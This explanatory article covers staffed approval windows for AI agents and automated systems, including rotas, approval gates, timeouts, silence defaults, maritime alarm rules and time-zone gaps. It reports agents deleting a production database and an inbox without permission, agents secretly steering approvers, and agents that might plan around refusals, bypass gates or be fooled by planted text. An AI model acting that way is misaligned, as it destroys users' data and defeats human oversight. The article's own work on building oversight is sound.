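# Staffed windows for on-call human approvers of automated systems: time zones, holidays and follow-the-sun rotas

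## What is a staffed window, and what is it meant to prevent?

A staffed window is the set of hours when a person can be relied on to approve, refuse or stop an automated system's actions. Outside those hours, the system must either wait or act with nobody available to object. Organisations create staffed windows by employing people in shifts or by putting them on call, which means they agree to answer a phone or pager both during and outside working hours.

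Suppose a software company's office is open from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. At 18:30 on a Friday, an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, is running a clean-up job and its next step is to delete a customer database. Company rules require a person's permission, so the agent sends a request, but the only employee who can approve it has gone home. The office reopens at 09:00 on Monday, 62 and a half hours later. If the software treats silence as consent, the agent deletes the database before anyone can refuse. If it treats silence as refusal, the database is safe but the job is paused all weekend. A staffed window is meant to prevent such deletions without delaying the work for longer than the company can tolerate.

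The employee in the example is an *on-call approver*, a person who has agreed to be reachable during set hours to approve, refuse or stop an automated action. This employee agreed to cover office hours only. The *rota* is the schedule of who is on call at each moment, and it lists nobody for Friday at 18:30. The *response deadline* is the longest time a request or alarm can wait for a human decision before harm may follow. The *default on silence* is what the system does if nobody answers by then. Many organisations also keep an *escalation chain*, an ordered list of people to contact when the first does not answer, but this company's list had only one person on it.

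### Approval before an action, response after an alarm

Organisations use staffed windows for two jobs. In prior approval, the system stops before a risky step and waits for a person to approve or reject it. In alarm response, a person steps in when something goes wrong while the system is acting. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running, describes engineers who do both jobs, managing outages and vetting changes to live systems. An alarm that pages the engineer takes precedence over almost everything else, whereas a software release can wait for business hours.

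Waiting for approval usually causes only delay, as long as the system treats silence as a refusal. After an alarm, damage can grow with every minute. Google bases its response times on how much downtime a service is allowed. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time may be down for about 13 minutes in a quarter, so the engineer has to react within minutes. Typical response times are 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 for the rest. AI agents can do harm faster than that. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An engineer who responded in five minutes would have been too late to save any of them.

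A real deletion much like the one in the example happened on 24 April 2026, also a Friday, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, wiped the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds without asking anyone. The founder alerted the head of Railway, the hosting company, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the founder still did not know whether Railway could recover the data, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Railway eventually recovered it. No rota at PocketOS would have prevented the deletion, because no request reached a person. A staffed window protects only against actions that a technical gate blocks until someone answers.

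Tom's Hardware reported that Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to all deletions so that customers can undo them. This in effect extended the response deadline for a deletion from seconds to two days, which is a large improvement. However, a deletion that starts at 18:30 on a Friday becomes final at 18:30 on Sunday, 14 and a half hours before the office in the example opens.

Responding to alarms generally requires a longer staffed window than approving requests in advance. An approver can grant a request at 16:55 on Friday and leave, and the job can go wrong at 19:00. Restricting approvals to office hours therefore confines the risk to those hours only if the jobs also finish within them.

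People who use coding agents heavily seem to move from approving steps in advance to responding to alarms. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an analysis by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who no longer checks each step in advance has to be reachable for as long as the agent runs.

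### Nominal and real coverage

*Nominal coverage* is the share of time for which the rota names someone. *Real coverage* is the share of time during which a request would get a competent human decision by the response deadline. The rota alone is enough to calculate nominal coverage, but real coverage also depends on the deadline, what the approver is doing when the request arrives, and whether they understand the request.

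An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose, unrealistically, that one approver is on call for all 168 hours of the week. For 40 hours they are at a desk and decide within 5 minutes. For 72 hours they are awake but elsewhere, and need 20 minutes to find a laptop and read the request. For the remaining 56 hours they are asleep and need 45 minutes to respond.

| Response deadline | Hours in which a decision comes in time | Nominal coverage | Real coverage |
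|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 168 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 112 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 100% | 24% |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 100% | 0% |

With a ten-minute deadline, round-the-clock duty gives this company no benefit over office hours alone. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they leave out calls that fail to ring, approvers who fall ill and bad decisions.

An escalation chain helps only when the deadline allows enough time to use it. Google describes teams in which a secondary engineer receives pages that the primary misses. If the system in the invented case waited 15 minutes before contacting a second person who was also asleep, the decision would come after an hour.

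A *follow-the-sun rota* tries to remove the 56 sleeping hours by passing duty between regions so that each works in its own daytime. Google favours this arrangement where there is enough work for two sites, because night shifts damage people's health, but concedes that it brings extra communication and coordination. This includes the *handover*, in which one person or site passes duty and open problems to the next. Sites in different countries also need a common clock for the rota. They can use UTC, the world reference time, because it has no seasonal clock changes.

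### The arithmetic of one office

A company with a single office and nobody on call has a staffed window of five eight-hour days, which is 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24%. Over a year that is 2,080 hours, and ten public holidays reduce it to about 2,000 of 8,760, or 23%. These figures are nominal. If there is only one approver, every lunch, meeting, day of leave and sick day reduces the actual hours further.

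The 128 uncovered hours in an ordinary week are four 16-hour weeknights and a 64-hour weekend. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, half of those that miss the window arrive on the weekend and wait an average of 32 hours for the office to open. The other half arrive on weeknights and wait an average of 8 hours, so the overall average is 20 hours. Few companies had reason to care about this delay when employees started their automated jobs by hand, because the requests then also came during office hours.

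### Agents that run day and night

People's use of AI still varies with the time of day. Anthropic data cited in Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* show that people ask Claude for the news around 6 am, draft business email in mid-morning and look for recipes at 6 pm. The models aren't tied to a daily schedule, and can now work for hours on their own.

By early 2026 some users were leaving agents to work overnight. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis described waking up to eight hours of finished work. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described agents that deleted her entire inbox despite an instruction to ask for confirmation first. She said she had to run to the computer, which she could do because she was awake and nearby. Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe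 said an agent might scan messages or track news while its owner sleeps, but Greenstein was not sure about letting it answer customer feedback, which amounts to a staffed window for some tasks only.

The length of a run matters as well as the time of day. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy at each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Agents have become more reliable since, but users have also given them longer jobs.

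The fullest figures on how agents and people share a working day come from Anthropic's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Agents had overtaken people only in March, as *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted. Yet Claude sessions spent around 80% of their time waiting for human input, a figure that the safety organisation Apollo Research discusses in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Human input can mean the next instruction or the answer to a question as well as an approval, so the 80% does not measure how long approvals take.

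It also shows where a company in a hurry will look to save time. If a session is 80% waiting, doubling the agent's speed shortens it by only 10%, while eliminating the waiting would shorten it by 80%. Pistillo and colleagues argue from this kind of calculation that competition will push AI companies to remove people from one step after another. A company can also cut the waiting by paying more people to be available for more hours. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This objection applies to both remedies. Keeping an agent busy probably does not matter if the pending action is a deletion that can safely wait until Monday.

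### Presence and judgement

A staffed window ensures that someone is available to make a decision, but not that they will decide well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this point about human oversight in general. Users who have to approve one prompt after another develop what is known as approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and its bleaker claim that long use of AI agents erodes the skills an overseer needs rests partly on early evidence. The narrower claim about fatigue is easier to accept, and it is reason enough not to treat a full rota as a reliable sign of safety.

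Even an attentive approver may follow the agent's lead. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had covert instructions to favour 86% of the time. That figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which people choose the same option unaided. Still, it fits an older finding in economics that people with formal authority to approve proposals tend to ratify what their agents propose.

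Agents can also produce more than people have time to read. Hochstein reports the Anthropic study's estimate of how long employees would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An approver doesn't need to read every word to approve one deletion, but does have to notice that this request is the one that matters. The agents give little help with that. One engineer in the study compared them to children who call for help with a juice box as urgently as for a bleeding finger.

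Suppose the company in the Friday example had paid a second approver to stay on call until midnight. The request, the ninth that day, arrives at 18:30 as one line on the phone of the approver, who is having dinner and approves it within a minute. The hour counts towards nominal coverage because someone was on call and answered before the deadline, but not towards real coverage, because the approver never found out whose database it was.

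## How does a system enforce a staffed window, and what does it do when nobody answers?

The approver at dinner had the authority to refuse the deletion but knew too little about it. Software that enforces a staffed window has to send the request to the right person with enough information to judge it. It also has to handle a window that has closed or will close too soon, and an approver who does not answer. Engineers usually call this software a gate. It sits between the agent and the tool that carries out the action, and the action cannot run until the gate releases it.

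### The gate, step by step

The outline below covers prior approval. The products described later each implement some of its steps.

```
gate(action):
    tier = fixed_rules(action)
    if tier is ROUTINE:    run(action), stop
    if tier is FORBIDDEN:  refuse(action), stop

    need = run_time + time_for_faults_to_show + rollback_time
    if now + response_deadline + need > window_end:
        hold(action) until the next window, then start again

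    seen = current state of everything the action touches
    start timer(response_deadline)
    for person in escalation_chain:
        send(person, action, reasons, consequences)
        wait for an answer, the end of this person's turn, or the timer
        if there is an answer, or the timer has run out: leave the loop

    if no answer:         apply default_on_silence(action)
    if answer is REFUSE:  refuse(action)
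    if answer is APPROVE:
        if the approval has expired
           or now + need > window_end
           or the current state differs from seen:
               start again
        run(action)
```

The gate first sorts actions by fixed rules. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, advises against relying on a language model to sort them if it reads the untrusted material behind the request, because someone could plant text there to make a deletion look harmless. The guidance recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer's approval for minor changes, and setting stricter approval requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

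Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for a toolkit that controls agents, sorts actions into three tiers: its example rules always allow document searches, always forbid deleting a database, and refer money transfers and emails to a person. The rules also allow any tool they don't mention, which is a poor choice for a real system because whoever writes them has to think of every dangerous tool in advance. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database without triggering an approval request, and rules like these would also have allowed the deletion unless they named the command it used.

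The rules also have to be somewhere the agent can't ignore them. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, ranks four places to put a rule. From weakest to strongest, they are the prompt, the code that directs the agent, the tool itself, and a system outside the agent's process. Summer Yue's agents deleted her inbox despite an instruction to ask for confirmation.

When the gate contacts an approver, AWS recommends that the message include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, with the main points highlighted. For the Friday deletion, the message would include the customer's name and the date of the last backup.

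Everyone in the escalation chain shares one response deadline. If each person gets ten minutes to answer, the gate can try three people before a 30-minute deadline but only one before a ten-minute deadline. Microsoft's Entra Privileged Identity Management, which grants administrator rights temporarily, avoids this limit by emailing every approver at once and accepting the first answer, though an email is unlikely to wake anyone.

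The final check exists because conditions can change while a request waits. The customer whose database looked abandoned on Friday may have logged in again by Monday. Besanson's version of the loop rechecks an action if the approver has modified it, but runs an unmodified one without reading the state again. That is probably fine after ten minutes and unsafe after a weekend. His loop also ends the whole run if a request times out, whereas an agent whose request is refused may plan something else.

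### The last safe start

Suppose a company wants to change the structure of a live database during office hours. The change takes 60 minutes to run, faults may take another 30 minutes to show, and undoing it takes 90 minutes. Someone has to be present for all 180 minutes, so if the office closes at 17:00 the change must begin by 14:00. This is the *last safe start*:

last safe start = closing time − (run time + time for faults to show + rollback time)

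If the approver may take 20 minutes to answer, the request has to arrive by 13:40. Requests for this change can then succeed during only 4 hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is 14% of the week, compared with the 24% during which the office is open.

The three times should be pessimistic estimates. If the company uses the average run time, a large share of its changes will overrun. If the three times add up to more than eight hours, no start time is safe, and the pseudocode above would hold the action forever. The company then has to split the job, staff a longer window, or accept that a rollback may happen at night. It also needs the approver, or a colleague who knows about the change, to stay until 17:00.

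### Calendars in real software

Azure Pipelines, which releases software in stages, has a business-hours check. According to Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks*, a stage that arrives outside the permitted hours waits for them to begin. If a missing approval or something else is still holding the stage up at closing time, the service withdraws the business-hours pass and runs the check again the next day. A pass granted on Friday afternoon therefore can't release a stage that night. The check controls only when a stage starts, so one that starts at 16:59 keeps running after everyone has left. An administrator can prevent this by working out the last safe start time and setting the permitted hours to end then.

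When business hours begin, all the waiting runs pass the check together, so twelve releases that piled up over a weekend can all start at 09:00 on Monday, when staff have just begun to read about the first. Microsoft offers a separate lock that lets only one run proceed at a time. The service fixes the list of approvers when the checks start, so if a manager adds a weekend approver on Saturday, that person cannot approve a request that has been waiting since Friday.

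Azure also lets an approver approve a release in the afternoon and postpone it to a set time. Microsoft's example is a release that waits for a low-traffic time in the evening. Fewer customers would notice a fault then, but the release would run outside the staffed window, when fewer employees would be around to fix it.

The same problem arises at closing time in Argo CD, a tool that updates applications to match a stored description. *Sync Windows* explains how an administrator defines periods that allow or deny these updates, with denials overriding permissions. The sync overrun option lets an automatic update that is already running continue after its window ends. In one documented example, the window opens at 09:00 for eight hours with this option on, so an update that starts at 16:59 may run past 17:00. With the option off, Argo CD blocks the update when the window ends, which may leave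 it half done. With either setting, Argo CD does not estimate beforehand whether the update will finish in time.

Schedulers for large computing clusters can go wrong in the same way. Debian's *calendar_conf* manual page, which describes calendars in the Grid Engine scheduler, warns that jobs may start in windows too short for them unless the administrator turns on resource reservation.

Chaos Monkey is a Netflix program that shuts down live servers at random to test whether services survive the loss. Engineers have to be available in case a service fails. The default hours in Netflix's *Configuration file format* are 09:00 to 15:00, Los Angeles time. The 15:00 cutoff is in effect a last safe start, since it leaves engineers in an office that closes at 17:00 two hours to deal with the last shutdown. The setup in Netflix's *How to deploy* plans shutdowns once each weekday. The listed settings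 include none for public holidays, so a company running the program with the default hours could lose a server on a weekday Christmas morning. There is a setting for a system that would alert Chaos Monkey to an outage already under way, but the published version contains only a placeholder for that system.

A similar program, Chaos Engine, handles holidays much more thoroughly. According to Thales' *Scheduler*, it follows the working hours and public holidays of Canada, the Czech Republic, France or the United States. It also treats a Monday before a Tuesday holiday as a holiday, because many employees take it off, and it runs no automatic experiments from 24 December to 1 January. The timer between experiments counts only office hours. This schedule reflects when people can help better than a list of weekdays does, though it still assumes that everyone works in one country. Chaos Monkey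 takes a named time zone, whereas AWS's *Blocked windows and allowed windows (in UTC)* requires UTC for its practice runs, so those windows shift in local time when clocks change.

Most of these products include a way to bypass the gate. Argo CD can permit manual updates while it blocks automatic ones, and Thales lets staff start an experiment on a holiday through a programming interface. An Azure administrator can bypass a check for an urgent repair, and the service records who did it. Some bypass is probably necessary because urgent repairs happen at night. The danger is that an agent with an administrator's credentials could bypass the gate itself.

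### How long a request stays open

The gate also needs a time limit for each request. AWS lists approval systems without timeouts or escalation paths among common mistakes, because the agent may stall indefinitely. Companies document limits ranging from five minutes to a month.

Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is sample code for a platform that keeps long-running jobs going through crashes. It pauses a risky action and cancels it if nobody answers within five minutes. Each decision carries the identifier of its request, so a late approval of one action cannot release another. The tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit also uses a five-minute limit. In Besanson's example, a manager has 10 minutes to approve a purchase order of €50,000 or more. Reviewers have 30 days to approve a job in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and releasing software, according to its *Reviewing deployments*.

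The table shows how these limits would affect a request made at 18:30 on a Friday if the office reopens at 09:00 on Monday.

| System | Time limit | Result at the limit | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sample | 5 minutes, adjustable | Action cancelled | Friday 18:35 |
| Microsoft toolkit | 5 minutes, adjustable | Refused, unless set to allow | Friday 18:35 |
| Besanson's purchase order | 10 minutes | Refused | Friday 18:40 |
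| Microsoft Entra | 24 hours, fixed | User must ask again | Saturday 18:30 |
| GitHub Actions | 30 days | Job fails | Still open on Monday |

A short time limit can cancel the benefit of having someone on call. The invented approver in the previous section needed at least 20 minutes to answer when away from a desk, so a limit of five or ten minutes would reject every request outside desk hours. Besanson ties the limit to how long the action stays reversible, but a purchase order waiting to be placed does little harm, so its limit could be longer.

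Entra's 24-hour limit is long enough for a weeknight but not a weekend. An employee who asks for administrator rights on Friday evening and gets no reply has to ask again, and a second request made on Saturday evening also expires before the office opens. GitHub's 30-day limit covers almost any holiday, but someone may approve a release four weeks after its author last thought about it.

The timer has to survive a crash. According to Temporal's *Durable Timers*, a timer can last for months, and one that expires during an outage fires once the service is back. Suppose a gate holds an action until 09:00 on Monday, and the service is down from 08:00 to 18:00. The timer then fires an hour after the office has closed. So the gate must check the window again after every wait, including those it scheduled.

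### Four defaults on silence

Once the time runs out, the system can refuse the action, hold it until the next window, move to a safe state or proceed.

When nobody answers, the system usually refuses the action. AWS recommends contacting secondary reviewers or management first and then, typically, blocking the operation. Microsoft reasons that an action too minor to block would not have needed a person's approval. Refusal works well when doing nothing is safe, but work is lost, and someone has to notice the refusal and ask again. An agent that can plan again after a refusal may also search all night for another route to the same result, so the gate has to cover those routes too.

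If the system holds the action, the agent doesn't have to request it again. Azure's business-hours check holds stages overnight, and GitHub keeps a job waiting for up to a month. But an approver may then have to judge 40 requests at once on Monday, which makes careless approvals likely. The held actions can also conflict. If the agent asked on Friday to delete a database and on Saturday to copy it, approving the requests in the order they arrived destroys the data before it can be copied.

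Moving to a safe state means limiting the harm until a person arrives. After an unanswered alarm about a clean-up job, for instance, the system might make the database read-only and withdraw the job's credentials. Customers could still look up their records but not change them. Engineers have to choose this state in advance and test that the system can reach it. Some systems have no safe state.

A system that proceeds when nobody answers treats silence as consent. Microsoft's toolkit permits this for less critical actions but describes it as rare. Besanson objects that it removes human control exactly when approvers have more requests than they can handle. It also means that an attacker who can choose when a request arrives needs only to send it at 03:00, or send 200 others first, to get it through without review.

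### When stopping is dangerous: unattended engine rooms

Refusing and holding are safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Things do get worse when a half-finished database change has locked customers out, or when the request is to disconnect a server that an intruder is using. Similarly, shutting down a ship's engine protects the engine, but a ship without power in a narrow channel may run aground within minutes.

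Many cargo ships nevertheless leave the engine room empty at night. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted safety advice for them in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). Requirements for unattended engine rooms were later added to chapter II-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. The Government of Canada's *Schedule VIII Remote Control and Monitoring Systems in Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces* requires remote monitoring to be as safe as having engineers on continuous watch beside the machines.

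The New Zealand Gazette's *Maritime Safety Regulations* require a ship's machinery alarm to connect to the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, to at least one engineer's cabin. The alarm must also alert the officer on the bridge to anything that needs their attention. If nobody attends to it at the machinery within a limited time, a separate engineers' alarm goes off. British rules, in *Part VIII Boilers and Machinery* (2004), require that second alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation. One engineer can therefore take the first call while the others sleep, and the second alarm wakes them if that engineer does not respond.

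The American version, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a second alarm to sound if nobody acknowledges the first within the time an engineer needs to reach the control centre from the engine room or the living quarters. Software teams could set their time limits by measuring how long an approver takes to get to a laptop at night. The American alarm also sounds when the alarm system loses its normal power supply. Without this rule, engineers could mistake a broken alarm for a quiet night. A gate has the same problem when its paging service fails, so it should treat that failure as an alarm.

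The Government of Canada's *Marine Personnel Regulations* (2023) withdraw the permission to leave the engine room from vessels of at least 500 gross tonnage while they are manoeuvring or in a narrow channel. This is probably because there is time to wake someone after a failure in open water but not in a channel. A company could similarly require an approver to be at a desk, rather than on call, during a payroll run.

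Real ships fall well short of this design. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels. MarineLink's report on the study, *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea*, said that alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods on ships with unattended machinery spaces. Some crews had silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the circuits. Although 11 vessels are a small sample of the world's fleet, they produced enough alarms for the findings to be taken seriously.

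Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes an earlier observation of a cruise ship's departure, in which the watchkeeper silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in all. Some of the alarms that weren't observed did not sound because the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them. A gate should therefore keep its timer running when someone mutes a notification, and stop it only when someone makes a decision.

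In January 2026, the institute that represents marine engineers asked the IMO for separate standards on the number, type and priority of engine-room alarms. The IMO was considering whether to put the alarms under the standard for bridge alerts instead, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*.

### What waiting costs

A company can try to choose between waiting and proceeding by comparing their expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *W* the cost of delaying a harmless one until someone can approve it. Proceeding costs *p* × *H* on average. Waiting costs (1 − *p*) × *W*, because delaying a harmful action loses nothing of value. On this rule, the system should proceed on silence only if

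*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *W*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $500,000 and waiting costs $100 an hour. Proceeding then has an expected cost of $5,000 no matter when the request arrives, but the cost of waiting depends on when the office next opens. The last column of the table gives *W* / (*H* + *W*), the highest *p* at which the rule favours proceeding.

| Gap until someone can answer | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of proceeding | Cheaper choice | Proceed if *p* is below |
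|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours (19:00 to 09:00 on a weeknight) | $1,386 | $5,000 | Wait | 0.28% |
| 62 hours (Friday 19:00 to Monday 09:00) | $6,138 | $5,000 | Proceed | 1.22% |
| 86 hours (the same, with Monday a holiday) | $8,514 | $5,000 | Proceed | 1.69% |

The action is as dangerous on Friday as on Wednesday. The rule recommends running it without approval on Friday only because the wait for an approver is longer. It switches from waiting to running the action when the gap reaches about 50 and a half hours, so any longer gap creates pressure to let the system act alone. A manager who sees a delayed job every Monday will feel this pressure without calculating the threshold.

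The rule doesn't consider shortening the gap. Suppose one approver checks the queue at 10:00 on Saturday. A request from Friday at 19:00 now waits 15 hours, at an expected cost of $1,485. A request that arrives just after the check waits 47 hours, at an expected cost of $4,653, which is still cheaper than proceeding. One short check a week therefore makes waiting the better choice at every hour of an ordinary week. For the Friday request, the check saves $3,515 on average compared with letting the action run, provided the approver catches the harmful cases. A holiday on Monday would require another check, because the gap after Saturday's check would otherwise be 71 hours.

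The rule is least trustworthy for irreversible harm, because a company that cannot survive the bad outcome cannot rely on the average. If one such request arrives on each of 50 weekends a year, proceeding saves about $57,000 a year on average compared with waiting, but carries a 39% chance of at least one $500,000 loss. A large company might accept that risk, but a loss that size could put a small one out of business, and its customers, who may lose their records, have no share in the savings.

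Besanson reaches the same inequality from the other direction, by imagining an agent that earns a reward *G* if a risky action succeeds and incurs a penalty *M* if it breaks a rule, which happens with probability ε. The agent gains by taking the risk when (1 − ε)*G* − ε*M* is above zero, or equivalently when ε is below *G* / (*G* + *M*). However large the penalty, the agent still gains if ε is small enough. He concludes that a rule nobody may break has to be enforced by an absolute block rather than a penalty. His example proves only that penalties fail in some cases, but deleting the only copy of a customer's data looks like one of them.

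Nobody knows *p* precisely either. If 300 similar actions have all gone well, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of clean trials). To show that *p* is below the 0.28% needed to proceed on a weeknight, the company would need more than 1,000 clean trials of the same kind of action, and a gate picks out the unusual ones. On a Friday the decision depends on whether *p* is 1.2% or 1.3%, a difference that no company could measure and that a team in a hurry can easily dismiss. Requests from the same agent can also share a fault, so 20 requests approved over a weekend because nobody answered may all go wrong together.

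Making the action reversible changes the calculation more reliably than a better estimate of *p* would. If the company could restore the database for $20,000, the expected cost of proceeding would be $200, which is cheaper than waiting even on a weeknight. The undo period must last until someone has returned and had time to notice the mistake.

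## How do time zones and clock changes leave hours uncovered?

The gate described above compares the current time with the end of the staffed window. Computers generally count time in UTC, but people agree to work from 09:00 to 17:00 local time, so the software has to convert between the two. This works on most days, and hours go uncovered mainly when two regions change their clocks on different dates or when a government changes its time rules faster than software companies update their products.

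### Fixed offsets and named zones

A *fixed offset* such as UTC+1 is a constant difference from UTC, so 09:00 at UTC+1 is always 08:00 UTC. A *named zone* such as Europe/Paris is a set of rules for the local time in one place. Paris is at UTC+1 in winter and UTC+2 in summer, so 09:00 there is 08:00 UTC in January and 07:00 UTC in July. Abbreviations are less reliable because people use them loosely. CET (Central European Time) strictly means UTC+1, but a Parisian who writes "07:00 CET" in July almost certainly means Paris local time.

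The rules for named zones come from a database published by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which manages codes and numbers that internet software relies on. For each zone, the database lists past offsets, when they changed, and the rule for future changes. *Building On-call* (Course, 2024), an account of how the software company incident.io wrote its on-call scheduler, names Paul Eggert, a professor at UCLA, as the database's maintainer. A comment at the top of IANA's *tzdb data for North and Central America and environs* calls the file "by no means authoritative" and invites readers to send corrections to a public mailing list. Phones, servers and calendars around the world use copies of this data.

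Software should store a future shift as a local time plus a named zone, and convert it to UTC only when necessary. Suppose a manager in Vancouver entered a shift in February 2026 for 09:00 on Monday 2 November. The rules at the time put Vancouver at UTC−8 in November, so software that saved only the UTC time would have saved 17:00. British Columbia then decided to stay on UTC−7, so 17:00 UTC that day was 10:00 in Vancouver, and requests would have started to reach the approver an hour after their shift began. Software that saved "09:00, America/Vancouver" would have moved the start to 16:00 UTC once it had the new rules. CalConnect (2006), a consortium of calendar software makers, gave this as a reason for calendar entries to keep their time zone.

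*Building a fair on-call rotation across European and North American timezones* (2026), a guide also from incident.io, contradicts this by recommending that all times be stored in UTC. UTC is right for a log of past alarms, because no later law can change when an alarm went off. But a shift that starts at nine in the morning is set in local time, and a law can change which UTC time that corresponds to. The scheduler that Course describes is closer to CalConnect's view. It uses UTC for most of its work but lets users define working hours in local time, and converts them in a few well-tested places.

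### Local times that occur twice or not at all

One night in March, New York's clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00, so 02:30 doesn't exist. One night in November, they go back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 occurs twice. If an eight-hour shift spans the change and keeps its usual start and end times, it lasts seven hours in March and nine in November.

*Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)* (Desruisseaux, 2009), also known as RFC 5545, defines a format that calendar programs use to exchange events. If a local time occurs twice because clocks go back, it refers to the first occurrence. When clocks go forward and skip a local time, programs interpret that time using the UTC offset from before the change, so a skipped 02:30 becomes 03:30.

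The original text was inconsistent about repeating events, though. In one passage, programs were to ignore any repetition that falls on a nonexistent local time, while in another they were to interpret it by the rule above. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records the contradiction and settles it in favour of the second passage. Under the corrected rule, a weekly shift that normally starts at 02:30 on Sundays starts at 03:30 on the night of the change, with no real time lost. A program that follows the other passage drops the whole shift.

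Job schedulers also handle clock changes differently. A job set for 01:30 does not run on a day when the clocks skip that time, according to Oracle's *Understand Schedule Integration Behavior When Using the Local Time Zone*. In an example from Qlik's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for data software, a job that runs every 20 minutes runs at 01:40 and is next scheduled for 02:00. The clocks then go back from 02:00 to 01:00, so the next run comes 80 minutes after the last. If a company used such a job to check for unanswered requests, nobody further down the escalation chain would hear about one for over an hour.

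Scheduling by elapsed hours instead of clock times causes a different error. Dell's *PowerProtect Cyber Recovery*, a support page for a backup product, warns that jobs set to run every 24 hours will run an hour early or late after a clock change, and the only fix is to edit each schedule by hand. Shifts should therefore follow local clock time, but response deadlines should count elapsed minutes. Suppose an approval gate in New York receives a request at 01:55, just before the clocks go back, and sets a ten-minute deadline of 02:05 local time. The deadline will arrive 70 minutes later, because the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 repeats. Handovers are best scheduled well away from early Sunday morning.

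### A two-site rota in 2027

Clock changes can leave gaps between regions for weeks. *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, an engineer's list of recommendations, describes a rota that worked well for teams in Europe and California. The Europeans cover 07:00 to 19:00 Central European Time, and the Californians cover 10:00 to 22:00 Pacific Time. It warns that clock changes misalign these shifts by an hour for a few weeks each year.

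The United States and the European Union change their clocks on different dates in 2027. According to Lightman's *Permanent daylight saving time bill awaiting US Senate action*, US clocks change on the second Sunday in March and the first Sunday in November. In 2027, those are 14 March and 7 November. The European Commission's calendar, reproduced in Origo's *Óraátállítás 2026* (2026), gives 28 March and 31 October.

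| Period in 2027 | Europe on duty (UTC) | California on duty (UTC) | Nobody on duty (UTC) | Both on duty (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 14 March | 06:00–18:00 | 18:00–06:00 | None | None |
| 14–28 March | 06:00–18:00 | 17:00–05:00 | 05:00–06:00 | 17:00–18:00 |
| 28 March–31 October | 05:00–17:00 | 17:00–05:00 | None | None |
| 31 October–7 November | 06:00–18:00 | 17:00–05:00 | 05:00–06:00 | 17:00–18:00 |
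| From 7 November | 06:00–18:00 | 18:00–06:00 | None | None |

The rota covers all 24 hours in both winter and summer. But in the weeks when California is on summer time and Europe isn't, the Californians finish at 05:00 UTC and the Europeans start at 06:00. This leaves an hour uncovered on 13 mornings from 15 to 27 March and eight from 31 October to 7 November, or 21 hours in all. The two sites also overlap for 21 hours in those weeks, so total hours worked are the same as usual, and a manager who checks only the total won't see the gap.

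Nominal coverage for the year is still 99.76%. The gap's effect depends on the response deadline. If the European approver answers waiting requests as soon as the shift starts, a request with a 60-minute deadline always gets a decision in time. Requests with a ten-minute deadline miss it if they arrive during the first 50 minutes of the gap.

Long jobs lose more time to a gap than short ones. The database change in the previous section needed someone present for three hours. With nobody on duty from 05:00 to 06:00 UTC, a change that hasn't started by 02:00 must wait until 06:00, so the gate has to hold such changes for four hours a day, or 84 hours over 21 days. A gate that checks only who is on duty now will let the change start at 04:00, and the Californian approver will go off duty an hour later with nobody to take over.

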